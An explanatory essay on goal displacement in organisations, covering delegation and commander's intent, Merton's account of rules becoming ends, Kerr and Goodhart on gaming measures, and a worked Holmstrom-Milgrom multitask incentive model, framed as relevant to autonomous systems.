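# Goal Displacement: How Rules, Incentives and Delegation Change an Organisation's Goals, and What This Means for Autonomous Systems

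## Delegated goals, bureaucracy and commander's intent

Goal displacement happens when people in an organisation come to pursue a means in place of the goal it was meant to serve. The means may be a rule, a measure of performance or the survival of the organisation itself. The American sociologist Robert Merton described the process in 1940, in an essay on how officials come to treat rules as ends. Goal displacement presupposes delegation, in which one party sets a goal and another acts on it. The party that acts is usually an employee, an official or a military unit, but may now also be an AI system that works through a long task with little supervision.

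Economists call the one who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Many people in a large organisation are both. A colonel is a general's agent and the principal of several captains, so a goal set at the top passes through many levels of delegation before anyone acts on it.

### Why large organisations delegate

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in The American Interest, treats delegation as the central problem of any bureaucracy, public or private. Agents have expertise and are closer to local knowledge, so they need enough authority to use both, but the principal must still control their overall behaviour. He argues that the need to delegate grows as the organisation gets larger and its surroundings demand more skill.

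Armies have had to think harder about delegation than most employers, because they suffer the consequences of a late decision within hours. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how its officers should command, gives two reasons why a commander cannot make every important decision. The first is that nobody at headquarters is well enough informed. A lieutenant can see that a road is impassable while the general's map shows it open. The second is that combat requires more decisions than one person can keep up with, even if every lieutenant could send headquarters perfect information.

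Better communications therefore help with knowledge but can worsen the shortage of attention. Captain Bill Shafley, who commanded a US Navy destroyer squadron, gives an example in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*. His written orders told subordinates which information to report to him immediately. They obeyed, and he spent his nights answering telephone calls about tactical details that turned out not to matter. Before the age of radio, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, had likewise complained that a commander who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others, spoils it, and ends up with more tasks than he can finish.

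A principal who delegates cannot watch everything the agent does, and often cannot observe the goal directly either. A proxy measure is a quantity that the principal counts or rewards because the real goal is hard to observe. The number of completed training courses, for instance, can serve as a proxy for readiness for war. Gaming is raising the measure by means that do not serve the goal. An officer who signs off courses that his soldiers slept through has gamed the measure, whether he knows what the courses were for or has come to think of the signatures as the job.

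### Control by rules

Principals have two classic ways to keep others working toward a goal they have delegated. One is control by rules, and the German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of it in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. He used "bureaucracy" as a neutral term for an organisation of ranked offices, in which each office has fixed duties and higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials work from written rules and keep written files. They get their posts through training, live on a salary and expect to rise through a planned career. They owe obedience to the rules of the office rather than to a patron, and they are supposed to treat similar cases the same way, regardless of whom they involve.

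In a bureaucracy, the principal controls officials by deciding beforehand what they should do in each class of case. The official only has to recognise which class a case belongs to. His superior does not need to know the case or trust the official's view of the rule's purpose, because an inspector can check the file against the rule. Weber thought this technically superior to administration by local notables or a ruler's personal followers because it was faster, more precise and more predictable for the citizen. Salaries and careers also help to keep officials to the rules, because they give them something to lose by bending a rule for a friend or a bribe.

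Rules are weakest in cases their author did not foresee. An official who knows a rule but not its purpose has no guidance when conditions change, and one who knows both may still find it safer to follow the rule. Weber worried more that trained officials know so much more than the politicians nominally in charge of them that the politicians are amateurs dealing with experts. Rules reduce how much a principal needs to know, but they don't provide the knowledge the principal lacks.

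### Control by purpose

Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The US Army traces the practice to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. The reformers concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. After decades of argument and three wars, the German army wrote the practice, *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations of 1888. A subordinate received a goal, resources and a time limit, and his superiors expected him to act on the situation as he found it, even where this broke earlier instructions. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) adds that the practice grew out of an independence already present in Prussian society. If so, another army cannot acquire it just by copying the form of the orders, and the article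 questions whether the US Army will in practice develop the command culture its doctrine describes.

The method centres on the commander's intent. The U.S. Army manual of 2019 uses the definition from joint doctrine, which all the American services share, and describes the intent as a clear, short "expression of the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". It is meant to let subordinates reach the result without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned. The commander should write it personally, in no more than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It may also name a few key tasks for the force as a whole. The purpose it states is broader than the reason given for the unit's own mission, so that subordinates can see what the mission contributes to.

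The Army also tells commanders to use their intent to set the limits within which subordinates may act on their own judgement, and to identify separately the decisions that commanders keep for themselves. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for how their subordinates use it.

The case for putting purpose at the centre of an order is that tasks can change and contact can fail after it is issued. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* calls purpose the enduring part of a mission, since the tasks may change as the situation develops. The association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* points out that commander and subordinate may not speak again until the next lull in the fighting. Nelson planned for lost contact at Trafalgar in 1805. *C2 by Design*, a handbook on command and control (Alberts, Conley and colleagues, 2015), cites his advice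 that a captain who could not read the signals would not go far wrong by laying his ship alongside an enemy's.

Control by purpose demands more of superiors and subordinates than control by rules. A superior has to decide whether a judgement was reasonable given what the subordinate knew, rather than compare conduct with a text. Subordinates have to be competent and believe that an honest mistake will not end their careers. In *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley, the Canadian officer Colonel Bernd Horn warns that the method does not suit every person or situation, and may fail with inexperienced subordinates and some coalition troops. The US Army likewise asks its commanders to adjust the degree of control. A pursuit leaves room for initiative, while an air assault or a river crossing under combat conditions needs more central direction because many units have to coordinate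 their movements. Even then, subordinates must use their initiative when "existing orders no longer make sense in the context of execution".

Fukuyama recommends mission orders, which put this method into practice, as a model for civilian government. He argues that senior people, acting for their political principals, should set the strategic goals and give the lower levels as much freedom as possible in carrying them out. He calls the right amount of autonomy a "sweet spot". President Johnson, who reportedly picked individual bombing targets in Vietnam, left his officers too little autonomy. The younger Moltke in 1914 and Japan's Kwantung Army in the 1930s had too much, and in effect made their countries' foreign policy. He adds that elected governments are constantly tempted to bind their agencies with too many instructions or contradictory ones.

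Fukuyama's examples of success are the German campaign of 1940, the deep desert operations of the 1991 Gulf War and the armoured drives into Baghdad in 2003. These are weak evidence for the method, because the Germans of 1940 also had the tank and the mobile radio, as Fukuyama grants, and the Iraqi army was a much weaker opponent in both later wars. The German tradition also has failures. According to Alberts and colleagues, the high command in 1914 relied on a style of command that assumed its forces shared one picture of the battle. They did not, which may have helped the French and British escape defeat.

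Luck can play a large part in such stories, as it did at the Battle of Midway in 1942. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022) presents two naval aviators from the battle as models of initiative without orders. John Waldron thought his group was flying the wrong way, so he broke formation and found the Japanese carriers, but enemy fighters then destroyed his whole squadron. Clarence McClusky, short of fuel and with no enemy in sight, followed a lone destroyer to the same carriers. His dive bombers attacked just as another American squadron happened to arrive, and together they fatally damaged three carriers while the defenders were busy with the torpedo bombers below. Both men used their own judgement to pursue the mission's purpose, so their results give little guidance on how much freedom to give the next pilot. Fukuyama does not explain how to find the right amount in advance.

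### What an order leaves unsaid

No statement of purpose is complete. The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide a commander's intent into explicit and implicit parts. Explicit intent is what the commander communicates openly, through written and spoken orders and the questions and answers around them. Implicit intent is the expectations, beliefs and habits that people bring to those words. For example, an order to secure a village does not include an instruction to leave it standing, and the commander relies on the soldiers to know that they should.

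Pigeau and McCann draw this as a pyramid with explicit intent as the small tip. Implicit intent makes up the rest, with expectations from personal experience at the top, then those from military training and tradition, and at the base those of the wider culture, including its moral values. A commander can pass on explicit intent in a meeting, but people acquire implicit intent over years of training and working together. This would explain why a one-paragraph order can be enough between old colleagues but far too vague between strangers.

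Bryant, Blais and Baranski, who set out the scheme in another chapter of the volume by Stouffer and Farley, caution that several of its main claims still need testing. Nobody has shown that influence varies from layer to layer in the order the pyramid implies, and a person's beliefs rarely belong to one layer alone. They also see a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers treat shared intent as the cause of good command, they need a way to measure it other than by observing that the command was good. The distinction between what a commander communicates and what he takes for granted does not depend on the pyramid, so these doubts do not undermine it.

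Even the explicit part of a commander's intent can be lost as it passes down the chain of command. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 Horn, then commanding a Canadian battalion, gave his company commanders detailed orders covering the situation, the probable tasks and places, and his own intent. Months later he saw the three lines that one platoon commander had passed on: no idea what is happening, be ready to move, could be security tasks anywhere. At the other end of the chain, Shafley's staff turned his intent into such formal planning language that he ended up restating each order in plain words to his fellow commanders. These are personal accounts, so they show that such losses occur but not how often. Experiments on how well subordinates understand intent are relevant to the frequency.

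One old remedy is to have the subordinate explain the plan and its purpose before acting. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he would set out the work and "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within days with a plan and stated the purpose in his own words: to break up Johnston's army, damage the enemy's resources, and keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. Grant could then check what Sherman had understood before Sherman acted on it.

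### The bridge and the ford

An invented example helps distinguish three ways a delegated purpose can fail. A company has orders to hold a bridge until dusk so that a supply column can cross the river. At noon, headquarters diverts the column to a ford downstream. At two o'clock, the company is still guarding a bridge that nobody needs, and the column may have no protection at the ford.

Suppose the captain has heard about the diversion and remembers what the bridge was for. He stays anyway, because the order names the bridge and no one has changed it. If he moves and something goes wrong, he can be blamed for disobeying, but if he stays he can point to the order. After enough years of this, he may stop asking what orders are for and treat following them as the goal.

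Suppose that he knows just as much and is not afraid to depart from the text, but his superiors keep a record of bridges held and consult it when they choose the next major. Getting a column safely across a ford would not help him get promoted. The number of bridges held is a proxy measure, and he now pursues the reward attached to it instead of the order's purpose.

In a third version, the captain would willingly move, but he is out of contact with the platoon on the bridge, and he told its lieutenant only to "hold the bridge". A passing driver mentions that some trucks have gone to the ford. The news means nothing to the lieutenant, who has never heard of a column. The captain's order left out its purpose. Strictly speaking, the lieutenant has not displaced a goal, because he is pursuing the only one he was given.

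These cases look the same to an observer, because the same soldiers hold the bridge and headquarters receives the same report that it is secure, but they need different remedies. A captain who follows the text of his order to avoid blame needs permission to depart from it, and superiors who support him when a reasonable decision turns out badly. If he is acting to win promotion, his superiors have to change what they count. Explaining the purpose again would not help, because he already knows it, and more freedom would give him more room to serve his record. The lieutenant needs one more sentence in his order, and someone to ask him what he understood by it.

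Headquarters can ask the officer on the bridge why he is there to find out which case it has, but a captain who wants promotion has a reason to cite the order. A better test is to change one thing at a time and see whether he moves. The lieutenant moves when he hears about the column, the cautious captain when someone amends the order or promises to back him, and the ambitious captain when the ford also counts towards promotion.

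Staying may also be right. Headquarters may want the bridge for a counterattack it has not mentioned, or may have reserved for itself any decision to give the bridge up. Even if the captain understands the purpose perfectly, that does not give him the authority to leave, so if his radio works, he should ask.

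## Merton's argument: how rules become ends

Fear of blame kept the cautious captain at the bridge, and in time obedience might have become his goal. Merton tried to explain that change in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", which he reprinted with small changes of wording in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). The essay is about a dozen pages long and contains no data of Merton's own.

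Merton accepted Weber's account of what a bureaucracy does well, but thought Weber had almost ignored what the same structure prevents people from doing. To examine this, he began with trained incapacity, the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. The critic Kenneth Burke had illustrated it with chickens that learn to come for food when a bell rings. When the farmer later rings the same bell to collect them for slaughter, they still come, the best-trained first, because they have no way to tell that conditions have changed.

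Merton also drew on the philosopher John Dewey's idea of "occupational psychosis". Dewey used the term, in a non-clinical sense, to mean that a daily routine gives people a distinctive way of thinking, with its own preferences and dislikes. For example, an official who has spent twenty years sorting applications into categories will tend to see things in terms of categories.

### From reliable conduct to rigid conduct

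Control by rules works only if officials behave predictably. Merton argued that this discipline holds only if strong feelings support it. Officials must be devoted to their duties, keenly aware of the limits of their authority, and methodical about routine. The organisation therefore cultivates those feelings as well as issuing rules.

Officials' devotion to their duties is often stronger than the work requires. Merton compared the excess to the safety margin an engineer adds to a bridge's supports. An organisation has a similar reason to add a margin, because it can't know in advance what temptations will test an official's discipline. But unlike extra steel, which does no harm on an ordinary day, an official brings extra devotion to every case, including those in which the rule gives the wrong answer.

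The official's loyalty then moves from the aims of the organisation to the details of conduct that the rules require. Merton called this the displacement of goals, and quoted a formula for it: "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Officials come to see discipline as following the regulations whatever the situation. They stop judging a rule by its purpose, so they cannot adapt to cases that the rule's writers did not foresee. The extreme case is the official who never forgets a rule that binds him and so cannot help many of his clients.

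Merton concluded that the features that make a bureaucracy efficient in general also make it inefficient in particular cases. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a year, and officials who always follow the rule get 980 of them right. Officials who use their own judgement get 15 of the other 20 right, but they also make mistakes on 40 of the 980 ordinary claims, so they get only 955 right in total. Strict obedience is the better policy for this office, even though it produces 20 wrong decisions every year.

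A rigid decision is therefore weak evidence of a displaced goal. An official who remembers what the rule is for may still apply it to all 1,000 claims because he knows his own judgement is worse than the rule. But he could then send the 20 unusual cases to a superior with a note, whereas an official for whom the rule has become the goal would see nothing to report.

Merton thought that officials seldom see the problem fully, because the rules have taken on a symbolic meaning for them beyond their practical use. If he was right, researchers who ask officials whether they have lost sight of the purpose will get unreliable answers.

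### Where the attachment comes from

Merton looked for the causes of rigidity in the way bureaucracies organise work, not in the kind of person who becomes an official. The most important cause is the planned career. Promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension reward disciplined conduct over decades, and the official adapts to that prospect. The same devices make him worry too much about keeping to the regulations, which in Merton's view leads to timidity and conservatism.

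Promotion by seniority also gives officials little reason to compete with one another, so they develop a sense of common interest and defend it together, sometimes against the public and sometimes against the politicians they serve. Merton took an example from A. Lawrence Lowell's study of English government, in which permanent officials, as agents, use their knowledge of the work to manage their principal, the minister. If they feel that a new minister does not respect their position, they may withhold detailed information and let him make mistakes that he will be blamed for. If he tries to control everything, they may bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read.

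Pride of craft is a further cause, and it has little to do with material advantage. People who have mastered a routine enjoy doing it well and resent changes that outsiders impose. Merton found the same pride among pickpockets, who enjoy the difficult feat of emptying a left front trouser pocket despite the added risk. In an office, this pride can make following a procedure seem like a moral duty. A form that someone introduced to save time becomes the proper way to do things, and skipping it seems wrong.

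The last cause is impersonal treatment. General rules require officials to put people into categories, and the norm of impersonality discourages them from considering the particulars of a case. Clients, who are usually convinced that their cases are special, find the officials arrogant. Merton illustrates this with the Greenwich Employment Exchange in London, where the unemployed men whom E. W. Bakke studied complained that the clerks were harsh and superior. One man said that a labourer had seized a clerk by the collar and lost his benefit for it, and that the others in the room had felt like cheering. The men could not go elsewhere, as a private firm's customers can.

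Bakke himself, however, thought the clerks were too busy for pleasantries and showed little sign of harshness. Merton reports this in a footnote and concedes that the men's view came largely from their state of mind after losing work and status. So the Greenwich material is good evidence that clients resented the treatment, but not that the job had changed the clerks.

Merton saw a reason to keep the impersonal norm. When an official treats someone personally, his colleagues talk of favouritism or nepotism, and Merton argued that their indignation protects the organisation. Without it, officials would increasingly favour people who had friends in the office.

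### Calculation and attachment

Merton's account contains two explanations of why an official sticks to a rule that no longer serves its purpose. He may be calculating, because his career depends on a clean record and following the regulations does not put his pension at risk. Or he may be attached to the rule and feel that breaking it would be wrong, even if no one would ever know. Merton sometimes blurs the two explanations by treating the pension and the pay scale both as incentives to conform and as causes of the attachment. An official who at first follows the rules out of self-interest might well become attached to them over time.

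Officials resist reform partly because they stand to lose from many reorganisations. But they also identify with their way of working, and Merton thought this was perhaps the more significant cause. He called it "much too facile and partly erroneous" to attribute their resistance to vested interests alone.

Merton pointed to Gordon Allport for the psychology of how people become attached to rules. Allport's *Personality* (1937) introduced the functional autonomy of motives, the idea that an activity a person takes up as a means can become a motive in its own right and outlast the need that first produced it. For instance, a man who goes to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker. Merton regarded his own account as complementary to Allport's. He left the process within the person to Allport and described the social arrangements that encourage it,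 which Allport had left out.

The difference between calculation and attachment matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. Suppose the clerks in a benefits office reject every late form, however good the excuse. The director announces that no clerk will be punished for accepting a late form that comes with a doctor's letter. If the clerks believe her, those who rejected such forms out of fear will soon start accepting them. Those who feel that lateness is a kind of dishonesty will keep rejecting them, or will accept the letter but reject the form for some other defect.

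A bonus for each late form accepted might change what clerks who are attached to the rules do while someone is checking, but it would not change what they think their job is. The director may instead have to give the decision to other people, recruit differently, or let the clerks see what happens to the people they turn away. She may also have reason to keep some of that attachment, because a clerk who cares about the rules for their own sake is less likely to take a bribe when nobody is watching, which is the purpose of the safety margin.

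Economists' later formal models deal mainly with calculation and usually take the agent's values as given. Such models do not cover Merton's claim that organisations change what people value. Merton did not estimate how much of the rigidity in any office comes from calculation and how much from changed values.

### March and Simon's feedback loop

Merton's argument leaves a puzzle. If rigid officials keep annoying the public, their superiors ought to notice and loosen the rules. James March and Herbert Simon took this up in *Organizations* (1958), which *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019) describes as one of the most seminal publications in management. They rewrote Merton's essay as a set of causal links and added some of their own. In outline, the links run as follows:

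- Demand for control from the top → emphasis on reliable behaviour.
- Emphasis on reliable behaviour → fewer personal relationships, stronger attachment to the rules, and more sorting of cases into a few categories.
- These changes together → rigid behaviour.
- Rigid behaviour → more predictable work, decisions that are easier to defend, and more trouble with clients.
- Trouble with clients → a greater need for defensible decisions → more emphasis on reliable behaviour.

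In the last step of Merton's argument, conflict with the public makes officials more rigid. Suppose a claimant shouts at a clerk and threatens to complain. The clerk's safest reply is that he applied the regulation exactly as written, because a superior can then overturn the regulation but can hardly blame the clerk. The more complaints he faces, the more he needs that reply, so he becomes more rigid and provokes further complaints.

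Complaints to senior officials can have the same effect. Someone who believes a neighbour got better treatment will demand equal treatment for everyone, and a manager's easiest response is a stricter procedure and more checking. March and Simon noted that public organisations have to fit their service to the person and also be impartial. A complaint of unfair treatment may therefore lead to a remedy that makes the service worse for the next person with an unusual case.

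March and Simon thought it insufficient to say that rigidity becomes part of an official's personality, because this does not explain why people go on learning something that works badly. They answer that it works well for the official. This makes calculation a large part of the explanation again, since a clerk with no attachment to the rules would have the same reasons to use them as protection. It also suggests that a director could weaken the loop by handling complaints without judging the individual clerk, a remedy that Merton's essay does not offer.

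The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size. If nothing opposed the loop, every office would become steadily more rigid, and some do not. Merton identified one possible check when he wrote that a private firm's clients can leave. A firm that loses customers because it is rigid has a reason to change that a monopoly office lacks.

### Balchen's citizenship

Merton's fullest example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole in November 1929. Balchen had declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927. In June 1931 the Chicago Tribune reported that the Department of Labor had ruled against him because he had not lived in the United States continuously for five years. The Byrd expedition had taken him to Little America, its base in Antarctica. The naturalisation bureau would not assume that the base was American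 soil, because that would have meant deciding an international question outside its powers.

Merton found the newspaper report quoted in a 1935 book by the lawyer Thurman Arnold. He used it as an example of officials who keep so strictly to the rules and the limits of their authority that they cannot help the person they are dealing with. The bureau counted Balchen's service against him, even though he had sailed under the American flag and been an invaluable member of an American expedition.

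The law of the time weakens the example. For many years the statutes had not specified whether an absence broke an applicant's residence, according to *In re Naturalization of Pinner*, a later decision that reviews the history. An applicant could try to convince the court that he had reasonable cause for staying away (*In re Wilson*). The U.S. Congress (1929) then passed an act under which any continuous absence of a year or more "shall break the continuity of such residence". The act took effect on 1 July 1929, while Balchen was away with the expedition, which the U.S. Air Force's guide to his papers dates to 1928–1930. The court in *In re Roerich* considered the wording impossible to misunderstand.

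Even an official who badly wanted Balchen to become a citizen would therefore have had to give him the same answer, unless the official was willing to declare part of Antarctica American. The bureau's reluctance to do that looks reasonable, because a naturalisation office should not settle territorial claims. Like the captain on the bridge, the officials may have understood the purpose but lacked the authority to act on it. The Tribune's report does not show whether they valued the rule for its own sake, feared the consequences of bending it, or regretted it.

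The case does support a more modest step in Merton's argument, that general rules go wrong in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The 1929 act made an exception to the residence requirement for seamen with three years' service on vessels that were not foreign, but none for a pilot on a polar expedition. In 1936 the U.S. Congress eased the one-year bar for some people whose work kept them abroad, including some engaged in scientific research, so it had evidently not come to regard the rule as sacred.

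Balchen did not have to wait for that reform. In December 1930, a member of the House introduced a resolution to grant him citizenship by name. *Constitutionality of Legislation to Confer Citizenship Upon Albert Einstein* (1934), a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reports that the House never disposed of the resolution and that he meanwhile obtained citizenship under the general statutes. A federal judge in New Jersey admitted him in November 1931, about five months after the Tribune's report. The memorandum does not explain how he got past the one-year bar. A tribute in the Congressional Record (1999) credits a special act of Congress instead, but the memorandum is better evidence because its author got his information from the naturalisation bureau less than three years after the event.

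The same memorandum contains what may be a better example of displacement than Merton's. The Constitution empowers Congress to make "an uniform Rule of Naturalization". According to the Office of Legal Counsel, this was meant to stop the same person being a citizen in one state and an alien in another. The bureau's officials had formerly judged each proposed law to naturalise a named individual on its merits. By 1934, relying solely on the clause's wording, they had come to think that such laws might violate the requirement of uniformity. They seem to have held to the word "uniform" but lost sight of the problem it was meant to solve. However, they may just have made an honest mistake about the law, and the written record would look the same in either case.

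### What would count as evidence

Besides Balchen and the Greenwich clerks, Merton relied on Lowell's remarks about English officials and on other writers' general observations. He did not compare one office with another or follow any official over time. His central claim, that devotion to rules is often more intense than is technically necessary, is also hard to check because he gave no way to establish how much devotion is necessary. Without such a standard, a critic can in hindsight call any unwelcome decision a case of displacement.

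Merton's argument makes testable predictions. If careers create officials' attachment to rules, officials should become more rigid the longer they serve, even when their duties stay the same. The attachment should also outlast the incentives that produced it, so officials should keep following an old procedure after their superiors stop rewarding it, and even when nobody can inspect their work. Offices whose clients cannot go elsewhere should be more rigid than comparable firms with competitors.

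Some findings would count against Merton. If officials began using their discretion as soon as their superiors promised to protect them, calculation would explain most of their earlier rigidity. It would also count against him if long-serving officials were more flexible than new ones, which is quite plausible. A clerk with a secure job and twenty years' experience knows which rules matter and has less to fear from breaking the others. Merton linked secure careers with timidity, but security could equally give people the confidence to depart from the rules, as Peter Blau later argued from fieldwork in two government agencies. Alvin Gouldner, who studied a gypsum plant, objected that rules differ according to whose interests they serve.

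Selection is a further difficulty. If a survey finds that officials care more about rules than salespeople do, the job may have made them so, or people who already liked rules and security may have applied for it. Merton cited a French writer who suggested that bureaucracies attract those who value security above all else, and in his closing pages he asked how far bureaucracies select particular personalities and how far they modify them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same people's attitudes before they joined and again some years later, and compare them with similar applicants who went to work elsewhere.

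## Models of incentives: effort goes where it is measured

An agent can depart from a goal without being attached to rules. The ambitious captain at the bridge knew the purpose of his order but stayed because his superiors counted bridges. Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, collected similar cases in a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". He argued that people find out which activities bring rewards and concentrate on those, whatever their superiors hope for.

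One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. These mostly revealed underpayments, because policyholders who received too much usually kept quiet. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which the company also measured. New clerks soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Overpaying a doubtful claim improved every measure their managers looked at, so even clerks who understood and shared the company's goal had a reason to do it.

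Whether this was folly depends on what the company wanted. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations, including some he had criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. An insurer may want both speed and accuracy, and some overpayment may cost it less than investigating every doubtful claim. A gap between what an organisation rewards and what it hopes for is therefore not enough to prove a mistake. One would also have to know whether the managers had understood the trade-off and accepted it.

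### Goodhart's law

In the same year as Kerr's article, Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, described a related failure in monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities had given up direct limits on bank lending and planned to control the money supply through interest rates. They relied on past data showing that the amount of money people held had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience of running the new system troublesome and at times unhappy.

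In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew much faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart later attributed much of this to the reform itself. The relationship had held while banks worked under the old controls. Now that they were free to compete for deposits, they offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money.

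By 1975 similar relationships had broken down in many countries. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted entry, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst for whichever measure of money a central bank had chosen as its target. He told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the law in 1997 in its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

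Strathern's wording suggests that someone is trying to hit a target. In the British case of 1971–73, however, the banks wanted deposits and were not trying to influence the central bank's measure. The relationship broke down as a side effect.

Gaming came later, when the Bank of England limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits to hold down broad money, and the banks learned to arrange credit in forms that did not count as deposits. When the limit ended in the summer of 1980, broad money rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than twice the increase the Bank's staff had forecast. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target also want to show they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation they can see.

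Goodhart's law does not specify when a measure will fail or how badly. Economists have since built models of the agent's choice that do. *Incentives in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1998) presents some of these models as making Kerr's argument more precise.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an agent who divides his effort among tasks that the principal can measure with differing accuracy. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

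With two tasks, the model has these parts:

- The agent spends t₁ hours on task 1 and t₂ hours on task 2. The principal receives a value B(t₁, t₂).
- The principal has a measure of task 1, x = t₁ + e, where e is a random error with variance σ². He has no measure of task 2.
- Pay is linear in the measure: a salary s plus a bonus of b for each unit of x.
- The agent's cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on his total hours. He is content to work up to a certain point, and beyond it each further hour costs him more than the last.

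The agent also dislikes uncertain pay, to a degree r. In money terms, his contract is worth

s + b·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½·r·b²·σ².

The last term is the cost of risk. A noisy measure makes the agent's bonus depend partly on chance, so the principal has to pay him more to accept that risk. The salary only divides the gains between them, so the best contract maximises B − C − ½·r·b²·σ², given that the agent chooses his own hours.

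B does not enter the agent's calculation. If he moves one hour from task 2 to task 1, his total hours and therefore his cost stay the same, but his expected pay rises by b. This is true however small the bonus is and however many hours he already spends on task 1, so he keeps moving hours until none are left on task 2. He then adds hours to task 1 until the cost of one more hour equals b. The bonus makes him work harder, but he puts no effort into the task that the principal cannot measure.

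If b is zero, he works until he would rather not work another hour. He does not mind how he divides the time, so he is willing to divide it as the principal asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but has no good measure of his courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects these unmeasured qualities entirely. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to do so, and a penalty for punctuality is no better than a flat fee. She therefore does best to pay a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

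They suggest this is one reason deadline clauses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial building, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. They also mention the competing explanation that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void the deadline.

### A worked example

Suppose the value to the principal is 10 times the smaller of t₁ and t₂, so an hour on one task is useless without an hour on the other. The agent's cost is (t₁ + t₂ − 10)²/2, which is lowest when he works 10 hours in total. The measure is assumed to have no error, to keep the arithmetic simple.

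On a flat salary the agent works 10 hours. The principal asks him to spend 5 on each task, and he has no reason to refuse. The value is 10 × 5 = 50.

The principal now offers a bonus of 2 for each hour on task 1. If the agent kept working 5 hours on each task, he would earn a bonus of 10 at no cost. If he works only on task 1, he gains from each extra hour until its cost, t₁ − 10, reaches 2 at 12 hours. His bonus is then 24 and his cost is 2²/2 = 2, for a net gain of 22. The measure rises from 5 to 12, and the value falls from 50 to 0.

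A principal who saw only the measure would conclude that the bonus had more than doubled performance. A smaller bonus would not have been safer, because even at 0.01 an hour the agent works 10.01 hours, all on task 1, and the value is still 0.

If the principal could measure both tasks, he could pay the same bonus for each. The agent would again be willing to divide his time evenly, and the best bonus would be 5 an hour. This table compares the three contracts; the surplus is the value minus the agent's cost.

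| Contract | Hours on task 1 | Hours on task 2 | Value | Agent's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bonus of 2 on task 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bonus of 5 on each task | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

Under the flat salary, the principal and the agent are together 12.5 worse off than they could be if the principal could measure both tasks. The principal accepts less effort to keep it balanced between the two tasks.

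When the bonus ends, this agent immediately goes back to 5 and 5, whereas an agent with the attachment Merton described would carry on with task 1.

### When tasks compete only partly

The collapse to zero is so abrupt because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute, in the agent's cost, for an hour on the other. Real tasks often compete less directly. A teacher who is tired of drilling arithmetic may still have energy for a discussion. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula for an agent who does some work on both tasks even without a bonus for the second:

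b = (B₁ − B₂·k) / (1 + r·σ²·m)

B₁ and B₂ are the extra value from a little more effort on each task. The number k is the effort that task 2 loses for each unit that task 1 gains, and m is how fast the agent's cost of task 1 rises once he has adjusted his effort on task 2. (In their notation, k is C₁₂/C₂₂ and m is C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, where the subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost.)

The numerator is the net gain from moving the agent toward task 1. If an extra unit of effort is worth 10 on either task and k is one half, the numerator is 5. With an exact measure, the bonus should also be 5, half of what the principal would pay if he considered task 1 alone. If k is 1, the bonus should be zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than task 1 alone would justify. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the measure is noisy or the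 agent dislikes risk.

A principal who wants to set a bonus for one task therefore has to know what else the agent does. The bonus can do harm even when that task is measured perfectly.

### Choosing what to measure

George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, describes a performance measure by two properties in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Distortion is the mismatch between how effort changes the measure and how it changes the goal. Risk is the part of the measure that the agent cannot control. Baker argues that how closely a measure has followed the goal in the past is the wrong test for a principal choosing between measures.

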